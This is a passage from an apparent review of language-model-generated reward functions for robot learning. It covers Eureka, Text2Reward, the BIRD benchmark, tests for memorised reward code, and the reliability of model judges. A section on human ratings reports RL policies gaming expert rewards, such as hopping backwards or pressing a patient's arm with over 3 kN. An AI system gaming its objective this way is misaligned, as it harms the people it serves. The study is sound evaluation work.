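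Each method did best on the measure closest to the one it had used to choose rewards. Eureka chose them by success rate, while RDA had GPT-5 rate images of the trained policies. The final rating came from GPT-4.1, a different model but the same kind of judge, so it probably favours RDA. This can't fully explain RDA's results, since on ManiSkill it led on both measures, though by only 3 points in success rate.

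Model judges also make mistakes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared Claude Opus 5's ratings of task completion with the benchmark score, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On low-scoring policies, the model was about as accurate as human raters, who were off by about 0.23 on average. On high-scoring policies, the human error stayed the same and the model's rose to about 0.42. A judge like this can recognize failure but has trouble telling a good policy from a very good one, which is the distinction needed to compare expert and model rewards when both work.

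### Human ratings and gamed rewards

In the same study, two of the researchers watched 257 clips of policies trained on model-written rewards, from 22 tasks in four suites. They rated how fully the robot had completed its task and, except on Gym MuJoCo, how natural the behaviour looked. They didn't know which method had produced each clip.

On Meta-World, the completion ratings agreed well with the benchmark score (rank correlation 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was 0.57 on Gym MuJoCo, 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

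The low figures for Assistax and HumanoidBench have different causes. In Assistax, success depends on how hard a tool presses on a person's body, which is difficult to see on video. The raters' average was 0.45, compared with 0.24 for the score, and the score may well be more accurate. In HumanoidBench, the raters' average was much lower than the score's, at 0.10 compared with 0.33. The "score" for this suite was the reference reward as a fraction of the 700 points that count as success, so the 0.26 means that an expert-written reward poorly matched what people saw.

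Of 67 learned policies on HumanoidBench's walking and crawling tasks, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the clips show some flailing wildly. To check that the problem wasn't specific to reinforcement learning, the researchers scripted two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much of the reference reward as the learned policies.

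The backward hopper would probably also do well on forward speed, the simpler score that the study uses for walking in its main comparison. The policy that rocks in place presumably wouldn't, so switching from the reference reward to forward speed would fix only that problem.

On Assistax, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well on the reference reward even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kg. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent the patient's preferences.

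The faults in these reference rewards come from the experts who wrote them, not from the language model. But a supervised search makes such faults more harmful. It trains dozens of policies and keeps whichever scores best, so it is more likely to find a loophole than a designer who writes one reward, and nothing in the selection rule rejects a policy for exploiting one.

The study is small, and its correlations are imprecise. The 95% interval for Assistax runs from 0.00 to 0.76, and HumanoidBench contributed only two tasks. Both raters knew the study's purpose and knew the tasks better than most people would. They agreed well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 over the 24 clips both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 over 17 clips). The finding about gamed rewards is more reliable than the correlations, because few people would mistake hopping backwards for normal walking. It is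 also less typical of the other suites. Of the 75 clips the raters scored high for completion, they found 11 very unnatural.

The ratings also don't show whether experts' rewards produce better behaviour than models' rewards, since none of the clips came from policies trained on the reference rewards. Lee and colleagues did rate such policies, but they used GPT-4.1 as the judge. None of these papers includes a direct test, in which people would judge unlabelled videos of policies trained on each kind of reward.

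## Could the models have seen the reward code before?

Anyone can download the test suites, including the reference rewards, and language models train on huge quantities of public code. A model that saw the expert's reward in training might reproduce it. The comparisons so far treat the model's reward as its own work, so a copy would look like a tie with the expert, or like a win if a search then improved it.

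Outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-4 or Claude for reward code, but they can work out whether a model could have seen it from when each suite became public, when each model's training data ends (its knowledge cutoff), and what the prompt contains.

### Eureka's cutoff argument

Ma and colleagues argue that GPT-4 was unlikely to have learned much about their tasks from the internet. They used the March 2023 version, which has a knowledge cutoff of September 2021, and they note that both of their test suites came out "concurrently, or after" that date.

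The argument that GPT-4's training data did not include the reward code is strong for Bi-DexHands, which dates from 2022. It is weaker for Isaac Gym, whose paper appeared in August 2021, a month before the training cutoff. Code has little time to spread into other repositories and tutorials in a month, so the training data probably contained few copies of the Isaac Gym code, if any.

The training cutoff is also not exact. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says most of the training data ends in September 2021, but a footnote adds that the data include a small amount of newer material. OpenAI did not disclose how it built the dataset, so outsiders don't know whether the newer material included simulator code. OpenAI also disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had accidentally got into the training set. It found them by searching the data for test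 material, and nobody outside the company can run the same search for reward functions.

Tests of what models know suggest that cutoffs are meaningful but inexact. *Global-Liar* (2024) had GPT models judge 300 statements from after September 2021. All versions, including a March version of GPT-4 that is probably the one Ma and colleagues used, were markedly less accurate on these than on earlier material. The test covered facts, though, and the result may not hold for code. A stated cutoff can also be later than the point where a model's reliable knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimated that point as September 2023 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, although the company had declared a cutoff of July 2024.

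### Old tasks in new code

A new benchmark can contain old tasks. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (2024) similarly collected 818 Wikipedia articles created after GPT-4's cutoff to get questions the model could not answer from memory, but many of the articles covered older topics. GPT-4 classified only 256 as mostly about later events. Even then, it could answer some of the questions from memory.

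Isaac Gym is a similar case. OpenAI Gym, released in 2016, already had running tasks for an ant and a humanoid, so rewards for them had been public for about five years by GPT-4's cutoff. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that many of the Isaac Gym tasks were in wide use, even if GPT-4 had never seen this implementation. Eureka's rewards might therefore differ from the human ones only cosmetically, they write, which is why they measured the correlation between the two. The cutoff is much better evidence that GPT-4 didn't copy the Isaac Gym code than that it didn't reuse the ideas in it.

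Eureka's results are only weak evidence of contamination. All five of its losses to the human rewards came on Bi-DexHands, the newer benchmark, whose 20 tasks came out after GPT-4's training cutoff. But five losses spread at random over all 29 tasks would all land in Bi-DexHands about 13% of the time, and the two-handed tasks are also harder. Eureka matched or beat the human rewards on the other 15 Bi-DexHands tasks, which is good evidence that GPT-4 could do well without having seen the reward code.

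The same argument is much weaker for Text2Reward. Xie and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, but ten of their 17 tasks came from Meta-World, which had been public since 2019. GPT-4's training data could easily have included the first of Meta-World's two sets of rewards, and perhaps the second. The other seven tasks came from ManiSkill2, which was released in 2023 but had a predecessor, so some of its tasks may be older.

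Xie and colleagues remark that language models have little dense reward code to learn from. If so, GPT-4 had less to memorise overall. But general scarcity is weak evidence that GPT-4 had not seen the reward code for a particular benchmark, especially one as popular as Meta-World.

### Why the argument no longer works

Researchers kept using the same test suites as the models changed. Gao and colleagues ran RF-Agent on Isaac Gym with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and on Bi-DexHands with only GPT-4o mini. *LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (2024) gives GPT-4o's cutoff as October 2023. Both suites had been public for at least ten months by then.

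*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) introduced LEARN-Opt, a search for reward functions in which the language model also invents the measures for judging policies. The experiments used GPT-4.1 nano, which OpenAI released in April 2025 with a stated knowledge cutoff of June 2024. The five tasks are Isaac Gym tasks rebuilt in its successor, Isaac Lab.

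The table compares the cutoffs with the dates of the papers that introduced each suite. The code may have become public somewhat earlier or later.

| Source | Model | Knowledge cutoff | Test suites | Reward code public before the cutoff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4 | September 2021, plus some later data | Isaac Gym (August 2021), Bi-DexHands (2022) | Isaac Gym by about a month; Bi-DexHands no |
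| Xie and colleagues | GPT-4 | The same | Meta-World (2019), ManiSkill2 (2023) | Meta-World yes; ManiSkill2 no |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | October 2023 | Isaac Gym, Bi-DexHands | Yes |
| Cardenoso and Caarls | GPT-4.1 nano | June 2024 | Isaac Lab versions of five Isaac Gym tasks | Yes, for the Isaac Gym originals |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Unconfirmed | Isaac Gym, Bi-DexHands | Almost certainly |
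| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* | Claude Opus 5 | Unconfirmed | Gym MuJoCo (2016), Meta-World (2019), HumanoidBench (2024), Assistax (2025) | Almost certainly for the first two, probably for HumanoidBench, unclear for Assistax |

The two unconfirmed cutoffs hardly affect the conclusion. DeepSeek's report on its V4 models dates from June 2026, so DeepSeek-V4-Flash's training data would have to end more than three years earlier to predate Bi-DexHands. The gap between cutoff and release was 18 months for GPT-4 and seven months for GPT-4o. The Bird's-Eye study used a similarly recent model and lists possible leakage as a limitation because its benchmarks are public. Assistax is the newest of the study's benchmark suites, so its reward code is the least likely to have been in the model's training data.

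Later models may also have seen the rewards Eureka generated. Ma and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023 and promised to release them all. The paper's appendix prints several, along with the human reward for the kettle task and GPT-4's improved version of it. GPT-4o's training cutoff is also October 2023, so it is uncertain whether it saw any of this. GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably had the chance to see it.

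A model that had the chance to see a reward may still be unable to reproduce it. Liu and colleagues ran Eureka's search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the kettle task and got an average success rate of 0.44, although a reward that reached 0.91 had been public for more than two years.

Gao and colleagues' results on Bi-DexHands are stronger evidence. The human rewards for placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks work well, yet Eureka's search with GPT-4o mini reached less than half of the human reward's success rate on each task. The search had up to 512 candidates per task, and one faithful copy of the human reward would probably have closed the gap. GPT-4o mini therefore most likely couldn't reproduce the human rewards for these tasks, even though the code was public before its training cutoff. A larger model might be able to reproduce more of the code.

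### What the prompt gives away

A model can also get parts of the expert's solution from the prompt, no matter how early its training data ends. This prompt leakage is clear in Eureka's prompt for the Isaac Gym Humanoid task.

Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the observation code, to save money, to fit the code into its limited context and to avoid revealing the simulator's internals. But the Humanoid observation code also calculates quantities that the human reward uses. One is a "potential", minus the distance *d* from the robot to a target ahead of it, divided by the length of a time step Δ*t*. The code keeps the previous step's potential as well, and subtracting it from the current one gives

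$$\frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{\Delta t}$$

which is the robot's speed towards the target. If a step lasts a sixtieth of a second and the robot gets 5 cm closer, the difference is 3 metres per second. This difference is the main term of the human reward, and is nearly the same as the benchmark score, which measures how far the robot moves forward in each step.

The policy never observes either potential. They are used only to calculate a reward, so the prompt effectively contained part of the human reward under a descriptive name. The code also returns two vectors, "up" and "heading", for the direction the robot's body is pointing. These correspond to the human reward's terms for staying upright and facing the right way, but they reveal less about that reward because the policy observes closely related quantities.

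GPT-4 didn't always use the hint that the potentials gave. The appendix prints two successive rewards from one Humanoid search, and both take the forward speed directly from the robot's state instead. GPT-4 may have used the potentials in other searches.

Ma and colleagues' extra test on the older Gym version of Humanoid avoids this leak. The prompt gave GPT-4 a single array of 376 numbers and a comment explaining what each part meant, with no ready-made measure of progress. Eureka still beat the official reward on speed, so it doesn't need the leaked variables to train a fast runner. But the official reward for that version had been public for years before GPT-4's cutoff, so this test protects less well against contamination than the Isaac Gym version does.

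The leak also weakens Ma and colleagues' suggestion that people are good at choosing variables but worse at combining them. In ordinary Eureka runs on tasks like Humanoid, GPT-4's prompt included some of the variables the human designers had chosen, so its success there depended partly on their choices.

Gao and colleagues also give their model only the observation part of the code, so their Humanoid prompt probably has the same leak. Cardenoso and Caarls leave source code out of the prompt, but they wrote their descriptions of each system from public documentation and Isaac Lab's source code, which may have influenced which variables they described to the model. They also took their task objectives from Eureka. A model trained after 2023 could have seen nearly the same sentences in the paper that prints Eureka's rewards, which might make those rewards easier to recall.

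Text2Reward's few-shot version deliberately gives the model expert reward code from a similar task. For the two cube tasks, that code supplied formulas and weights. The example clearly helped on two of the six tasks that policies could not fully solve, where the few-shot version did markedly better than the zero-shot version.

Xie and colleagues used the few-shot version only on ManiSkill2, which came out after GPT-4's training cutoff. On Meta-World they gave GPT-4 no expert rewards, but its training data could have included them. The zero-shot results on ManiSkill2 are therefore the least likely to depend on existing expert reward code, and they cover at most seven of the 17 tasks.

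### Copying, recipes and engineering knowledge

*A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed definition of "contamination". For reward design, it helps to separate three kinds of prior knowledge.

The most damaging case is verbatim copying, in which the model reproduces an existing reward nearly line by line, including arbitrary constants. A copied reward would be no evidence that the model can design one. One definition in the survey counts a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model produce it.

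Copying the expert's reward can alone explain ties but not clear wins, because a copy should do about as well as the original. Copying followed by a search could explain wins too. If GPT-4 had recalled the expert's reward in its first draft, the search would have started from that reward, as it did when Ma and colleagues deliberately supplied it. Any win would then show that a search can improve an expert's reward, but it wouldn't show that a model can replace the expert.

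A model may also recall a known recipe without remembering any particular code. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) points out that contamination goes beyond exact matches, since blog posts, teaching materials and written solutions can pass on the structure of a problem. For a running robot, the standard recipe is to reward forward speed and an upright posture and to penalize effort. In the Humanoid search printed in the Eureka appendix, GPT-4 arrived at the same three parts, first combining speed with torso height and then adding a penalty for energy use in the next round. We can't tell from the finished code whether it remembered the recipe or worked it out from the task and the training record.

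Human designers reuse rewards too, as Meta-World's first designers did, so a model that recalls a reward recipe isn't cheating on a benchmark. But recall undermines the claim that the model will do equally well on a task for which nobody has published a recipe.

Eureka's most striking demonstration, the pen-spinning hand, is weaker evidence than it first appears that the model wrote a kind of reward it had not seen before. Ma and colleagues call the task truly novel, but they built it from Isaac Gym's task of turning a cube in a robot hand, replacing the cube with a pen. Eureka wrote a reward of a familiar type, for turning the pen to random orientations as in the cube task. Ma and colleagues then produced the new spinning behavior by training the hand further on the same reward with a fixed sequence of targets.

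Text2Reward's front-flip and leg-waving tasks are further from the rewards that ship with Gym MuJoCo, so they are better evidence that a model can go beyond a benchmark's own reward code. However, they have no expert reward for comparison.

General engineering knowledge is the least worrying kind. It includes keeping reward terms on similar scales, turning distances into bounded scores and dividing a task into stages. Experts have it too, so it undermines neither claim. It also makes rewards look alike even when none were copied. For example, Eureka's prompt includes advice to pass reward terms through an exponential function with an adjustable "temperature", so the many exponentials in its rewards are not a sign of copying.

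Contamination matters little to someone who only wants to train a robot on a standard task, since a memorized reward that works saves as much effort as an original one. Comparisons between two search methods are also fairly safe if both use the same model and prompt information, because both start with the same prior knowledge. Contamination can still hide a difference between the methods if the model has memorized a reward so good that neither can improve on it.

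## What do tests for memorised rewards show?

Most of the models in these comparisons could have been trained on the reference rewards. The easiest way to check whether a model reproduced them is to measure how similar its reward is to the expert's, and reward-design researchers have mostly done this. A more demanding test is to change the task so that a memorised reward no longer fits.

### Eureka's correlation test

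Ma and colleagues found mostly weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones on Isaac Gym. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two rewards rise and fall in exact proportion over a training run, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls.

The weak correlations are good evidence that Eureka's final rewards weren't copies. A copy would have a correlation of 1 with the original, even if GPT-4 had renamed the variables or multiplied the whole reward by ten.

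However, a low correlation can make two rewards look more different than they are. One of Eureka's rewards for opening a cabinet has a correlation of −0.30 with the human reward. It includes the term exp(20*x*), where *x* is how far the drawer is open. At the success threshold of 0.39, this term is about 2,440, while the other two terms never exceed 1. A reward equal to *x* would rank drawer positions in the same order, but its correlation with exp(20*x*) would be only 0.75 if the positions were spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. Such a difference in shape can't explain a negative correlation, but it can make two rewards built on the same idea correlate less than expected.

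The test also can't rule out recall in the first draft, because it appears to cover only rewards that had been through a search. If GPT-4 had started from a remembered human reward, four rounds of revision could have lowered the correlation by rescaling some terms and replacing others. Correlations between the human reward and all 16 first drafts would be more informative, but Ma and colleagues don't report them.

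Their appendix prints one winning reward from a first round, for turning an object in the ShadowHand task, and it doesn't look like a copy of the human reward. The simulator describes an orientation with four numbers, and reversing all four signs gives the same orientation. GPT-4's formula doesn't account for this, so a perfectly aligned object can receive almost no reward if its signs are the reverse of the target's. The human reward seems to use the true angle between the object and its target, judging by the terms that Ma and colleagues adapted from human rewards for their rebuilt baseline. GPT-4 therefore probably wrote its own, cruder formula, though this is only one draft for one task.

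Ma and colleagues attribute the especially low correlations on hard tasks to weaker human rewards. But in a chart caption they also describe these tasks as "less common in the reinforcement learning literature". Recall of memorised rewards would produce the same pattern, since a model has less to remember about a rare task.

Eureka's win on the older Gym MuJoCo Humanoid (7.68 against 5.92) has a similar weakness. Although a verbatim copy couldn't beat the original by 30%, GPT-4 could have recalled the official reward and then gained speed by weakening its terms for posture and effort during the search. Ma and colleagues give only the final speeds, so we can't tell whether GPT-4 did this or designed a reward from scratch.

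### Measuring distance from the reference reward

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a measure made for comparing rewards, called EPIC distance. Plain correlation has the drawback that potential-based shaping can change a reward's value at every step without changing which policy is best, so two equivalent rewards may look unrelated. EPIC first converts each reward to a standard form in which any such shaping cancels out. It then takes the correlation ρ between the converted rewards over a sample of steps, and turns it into a distance:

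$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 if the rewards agree perfectly, about 0.71 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

The researchers ran ten searches per task and measured the best reward from each round. They tested four search methods: Eureka, RDA, CARD (which trains only one candidate per round) and an unnamed method first used for the racing game Gran Turismo. For each comparison, they sampled 1,024 steps from policies that were already good at the task. The last column of the table converts the distances for model-written rewards back into approximate correlations.

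| Suite | Model-written rewards | Random rewards | Approximate correlation with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, 10 tasks | About 0.2 (Gran Turismo method: 0.3) | 0.65 | 0.92 (Gran Turismo method: 0.82) |
| Gym MuJoCo, 4 tasks | 0.3 to 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.6 to 0.82 |

The model-written rewards were therefore much closer to the reference than chance, but they didn't generally move towards it as the search went on. On Meta-World, the distance rose significantly between the first and last rounds in 10 of the 40 combinations of method and task, and fell in only one. On Gym MuJoCo, Eureka and RDA moved away by 0.06 and 0.08, the Gran Turismo method stayed level, and only CARD moved closer, by 0.10. Rewards closer to the reference also didn't train better policies overall, so closeness to the expert's reward doesn't explain why these searches worked.

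### Memory, or few sensible rewards?

One explanation for the small distances is that the model had memorised the reference reward. Its search would then start close to the reference and move away as the model revised the reward, much as in the Meta-World results.

The other explanation is that these tasks allow only a few kinds of sensible reward. Almost any workable reward for opening a drawer credits the robot for moving its hand to the handle and for pulling the drawer out. In a successful attempt, the hand reaches the handle before the drawer opens, whatever the exact formulas. Since the study sampled its steps from successful policies, most reasonable rewards would probably look similar to the reference. Memorisation isn't needed to explain the drift either, because a model might begin with a standard reward and add less usual terms later.

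In another part of the study, the researchers tested whether each candidate reward for four Meta-World tasks gave a scripted expert a higher score than a random policy. All of the roughly 600 candidates did, which shows how easy it is to write a roughly correct reward. But a reward that passes this test can still be hard to learn from.

The Gym MuJoCo results fit the memory explanation poorly. These reference rewards are older and simpler than Meta-World's, so they should be easier for a model to recall, yet the model-written rewards were further from them than from Meta-World's. CARD's results are especially useful because it trains one candidate per round, so its first-round reward has not been selected from several candidates. On Reacher and Swimmer, those first rewards were about as far from the reference as random rewards. The Reacher reference is just the negative distance to a target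 minus a penalty for effort. If the model had recalled it, the first reward's distance from the reference would have been near zero.

Neither point settles whether the model memorised rewards for Meta-World. EPIC may also exaggerate the differences on Gym MuJoCo, because once a good policy has reached its target, the main reward term hardly varies and minor terms can dominate the correlation. Averages can hide occasional copying. If one reward in five were an exact copy and the rest were each at a distance of 0.25, the average distance would still be 0.2.

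A second human's reward for the same task would be a better baseline than random rewards, and Meta-World has two complete human-written sets, V1 and V2. If these are typically about 0.2 apart, a model's reward at that distance is about as close as a separate designer's would be. If they are 0.5 apart, memory becomes a more likely explanation for the model's closeness. The study does not make this comparison.

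### Older and newer tasks in Text2Reward

Text2Reward contains a natural experiment. GPT-4 could have seen the reference rewards for the ten Meta-World tasks, but probably not those for the seven newer ManiSkill2 tasks. If GPT-4 relied on memory, the four tasks where it did worse than the expert should mostly come from ManiSkill2.

Seventeen tasks are too few to test this well. If the four losses were spread at random, all four would be on ManiSkill2 tasks only 1.5% of the time, but at least three would be 16% of the time. The result would therefore be convincing only if all four losses were on ManiSkill2.

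The two suites also differ in other ways. Meta-World's V2 rewards were already well tuned, which left a model little room to beat them, and some prompts included a related expert reward only on ManiSkill2. GPT-4 beat the ManiSkill2 expert at picking up a cube and opening a cabinet door, but both wins involved rewards written with such an example in the prompt, which makes them weaker evidence against memorisation.

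Researchers could remove many of these differences by running both suites with two models, one with a training cutoff before ManiSkill2's release and one with a cutoff after. The newer model would probably do better on both suites. But if memorised rewards help, its advantage should be larger on ManiSkill2, because only it could have been trained on that suite's rewards.

### Methods from code benchmarks

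Researchers studying general programming benchmarks have more direct tests for contamination. The most reliable is to search the training data, which is possible only when the developer has published it. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the data behind StarCoder, an open code model, for material from 83 benchmarks. Their software compared about 1.7 trillion pairs of texts and flagged 6,643 possible duplicates, which eight people checked. On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's items had leaked, but every item in one benchmark, QuixBugs, had. One cause of heavy leakage was that the training data directly included a benchmark's files. Reference rewards sit in public code repositories alongside their simulators, so they could leak in the same way.

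StarCoder-7B's success rate on leaked problems from one benchmark was 4.9 times its rate on the others, but the leaked problems might have been easier. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) tested this explanation on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. StarCoder models did better on problems whose solutions were in their training data. Models trained on a different collection generally did worse on those same problems, so easiness can't explain the result. Researchers could make the same comparison for reward design, using two open models, only one of which was trained on the reward code.

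Searching for exact text isn't enough, though. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, another open model, for "semantic duplicates", which have the same content as a test item in different words or code. They found duplicates of every MBPP problem and of 76% of the problems in a set from the programming site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Reward code also has close equivalents, because programmers rewrite popular tasks for new simulators.

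Spiesberger and colleagues also trained models on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It didn't rise on a related benchmark, but the model scored near chance there throughout. If reward design works similarly, a model that has seen the rewards for nine Meta-World tasks might write a better reward for a tenth, even if it never saw that task's reward. A clean test would then need a new suite of tasks, because leaving out one task's reward wouldn't be enough.

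Researchers who can't see a model's training data can try a membership test, which infers from the model's output whether it was trained on a particular item. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a stand-in model on part of a benchmark, then trained a classifier to distinguish the model's output on problems from that part from its output on other problems. The classifier identified over 65% of 108 problems known to be in StarCoder's training data. That figure alone doesn't show how often the classifier wrongly flags problems that weren't in the training data.

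This method would be hard to apply to rewards. It needs the probability the model gave to each piece of its output, which not every company provides. It also uses the share of tests that the generated code passes, whereas checking a reward requires training a policy. And a suite with 10 or 20 reference rewards offers very little data for training a classifier.

### What renaming variables can reveal

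Another approach is to change the names in a program without changing what it does. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict the output of programs before and after renaming. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1% on one benchmark and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another.

To test for memorisation, researchers gave the programs new inputs and counted how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On one benchmark, GPT-4o did this 13 times with the original names, 5 times with names that were hard to tell apart and twice with misleading names. The familiar names apparently helped it recall old answers.

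But renaming also removes useful information. When Le and colleagues asked GPT-4o to summarise whole classes of code, its score fell from 87.3 to 58.7 after renaming, because the names had helped explain the code's purpose. So if a model wrote worse rewards after renaming, that would not prove it had memorised them.

Good performance after renaming wouldn't prove that a model hadn't memorised the reward. In *LLM Performance for Code Generation on Noisy Tasks*, Sendyka, Cabrera and colleagues (2025) garbled programming and mathematics problems until people could no longer understand them, and every model they tested could still solve some. This didn't happen with problems published after the models' training cutoffs, which suggests that the models recognised the older ones from fragments.

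In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) propose similar controls for reward design. They would compare expert and model rewards on new environment variants that don't appear in public datasets, and question the model to check that it doesn't know the environment. They report no results for these controls, and neither Ma and colleagues nor the Bird's-Eye study reports such a test.

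In the closest experiment, from *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), language models wrote simulators, which are programs that imitate an environment. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, the code contained constants from public versions but had different logic. Arbitrary constants are therefore useful evidence of memorisation, since a separate designer would have little reason to choose the same ones. The researchers also used a modified version of a game that had no solution online.

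### A renaming test for one task

The Lift task from robosuite would suit a renaming test because its dense reward has recognisable numbers: up to 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for lifting. Researchers would ask a model for 100 first drafts of the reward with the original names and 100 with new ones, and train one policy on each. The new names should be ordinary synonyms, such as "workpiece" for "cube", so they remain informative. The researchers would do the same for an unpublished task of similar difficulty, to measure how much renaming lowers performance when the model has nothing to recall.

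| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| The reference's numbers disappear after renaming, but success on Lift doesn't fall | The model recalled the reward but didn't need to |
| The numbers disappear, and success falls more on Lift than on the new task | Success on Lift depended partly on recall |
| Success falls equally on both tasks | The new names were less informative, so the fall isn't evidence of recall |
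| The numbers appear with both sets of names | The model recognised the task from its structure |
| The numbers never appear, and success doesn't fall | The model didn't copy the code, though it may know the general recipe |

A third version of Lift could change the rules but keep the original names. For example, if the episode ended as soon as the cube left the table, the usual dense reward would no longer work. A model that still produced the usual reward might be recalling it, or might have overlooked the new rule, as models often do in first drafts. Renaming the variables in this version as well would help to distinguish between these explanations. If the model then adapted to the new rule more often, the familiar names had probably been prompting it to recall the old reward.

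The main test would require 400 trainings, as many as Ma and colleagues used for a single task. Suppose 80% of drafts worked with the original names on both tasks, and renaming reduced this to 60% on Lift but left the new task unchanged. The difference between renaming's effects on the two tasks would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

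## What happens when methods are compared under equal conditions?

Contamination matters less when researchers compare search methods that use the same language model, but other differences remain. Researchers usually test a new method against older ones in their own set-up, where the model, the learning algorithm or the number of training runs may differ from the original papers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* is the largest attempt to make these conditions equal, but it ranks the methods without including an expert-written reward. Three smaller studies include a human-written reward in the comparison.

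### Fourteen methods in one program

The Bird's-Eye researchers built a benchmark called BIRD, a single program that runs the reward-search loop. Each method is a short settings file that specifies what the language model sees, how many candidates it writes, how policies train, what signal is used to rank the candidates and which rewards survive. Eureka and RDA, for example, rank candidates by different signals, but both keep only the top one. In BIRD they use the same code to select it, so details such as tie-breaking can't affect the comparison.

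The team wrote settings for 14 published methods and ran six of them on 21 tasks: ten from Meta-World, five from Gym MuJoCo, four from Assistax and two from HumanoidBench. Claude Opus 5 wrote every reward, and all methods used the same learner within each suite. Each search tested 40 candidate rewards in five rounds of eight, with one training run per candidate. Each run lasted a million simulator steps, or 20 million on Assistax. The team ran ten searches per method and task on Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo, and five on the other two suites.

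| Method | How it searches | Candidates × rounds, as published | In BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Revises the best reward so far | 16 × 5 | 8 × 5 |
| R\* | Extends Eureka by swapping terms between rewards and refitting their numbers | 16 × 5 | 8 × 5 |
| REvolve | Keeps a population of rewards and combines them | 16 × 7 | 8 × 5 |
| RF-Agent | Arranges rewards in a tree and picks a branch to extend | 8 × 11 | 8 × 5 |
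| RDA | Revises the best reward, as judged from images | 4 × 5 | 8 × 5 |
| CARD | Revises one reward per round | 1 × 3 | 1 × 5 |

CARD used about a tenth of the simulator steps of the other methods, and the researchers ran it only on Meta-World and Gym MuJoCo.

The methods still differed in two ways. In most methods, the model saw the environment's full source code, but in REvolve and CARD it saw only a short outline. RDA also starts each training run from the best policy found so far, while the other five start from scratch. By the last round, an RDA policy may have had five million steps of training and a Eureka policy only one million, even though the two searches used the same total resources.

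### REvolve leads, and the rest are hard to separate

REvolve was the strongest of the six methods on every suite except HumanoidBench, where RDA did better. No other method consistently beat another by more than the 95% intervals.

In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) divided the population of rewards into "islands". The model creates a new reward by altering one from an island or combining two, and the new reward joins the island only if it scores at least the island's average. Hazra and colleagues argue that Eureka discards useful candidates by refining a single winner. REvolve's lead in BIRD supports this argument, though it doesn't show that the islands caused the lead.

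RDA's lead on HumanoidBench is less informative. It comes from two tasks, walking and crawling, with a complicated robot that probably needs long training. Since RDA was the only one of the six methods to carry policies over between rounds, it may have won through longer training instead of better rewards.

CARD did worse than the others, but by less than the researchers expected from a tenfold difference in training. It may be the best choice for someone with little computing power.

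### Thirty design choices

The researchers also tested which parts of a method matter. They switched on each of 30 design choices, some from published methods and some their own, in Eureka, RDA and CARD wherever it applied. They used nine tasks with five seeds per combination, and divided each change in score by the baseline's standard deviation. If a method averages 0.60 on a task with a standard deviation of 0.10, a choice that raises the average to 0.65 has an effect of 0.5.

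Only four choices clearly helped:

- keeping the checkpoint that earns the most under the candidate reward
- summarizing the feedback before giving it to the model
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the model four turns of conversation history

Ranking by task success gives the search access to the benchmark score, so the gain from it comes from better information. One of the four gains could also be due to chance. With a 95% interval, about one in 40 useless choices looks helpful, and the researchers tested 30 choices.

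The other 26 include ideas that looked important in earlier papers. Ma and colleagues found that Eureka's scores fell by 28.6% without the record of individual reward terms, but feedback on individual terms brought no clear benefit in BIRD. In RF-Agent, the model describes its idea in words before it writes the code. When Gao and colleagues removed this step, scores fell by 18% on Ant and 19% on AllegroHand, but adding it to other methods in BIRD had no clear effect. Keeping a population of 16 rewards and dividing it into islands didn't clearly help either, so it is unknown which part of REvolve made it the strongest method.

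Some of these choices may still have modest benefits that the experiment was too small to detect. Published methods already solved three of its six Meta-World tasks (reaching, opening a window and closing a window) almost every time, which left little room for any choice to help on them. The researchers say the nine tasks include all four Meta-World tasks that still had room for improvement, but their list omits one of the four, opening a drawer.

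### A method built from simple choices

The researchers then built an unsupervised method called ERA-U by adding five choices to RDA:

- The model describes its idea before writing the code, as in RF-Agent.
- Training keeps the checkpoint that earns the most under the candidate reward.
- The vision-language model that judges the policies gives two scores on a continuous scale.
- This judge sees data on the simulator's state as well as images.
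- A new reward replaces the current one only if it does better.

A supervised version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the reference reward, or by the success flag on Meta-World.

The researchers ranked all eight methods with chess-style ratings, based on head-to-head comparisons between searches. Ten searches per method give 100 comparisons per task for each pair of methods. The fitted ratings *R* predict the results as well as possible, and the predicted chance that method A beats method B is

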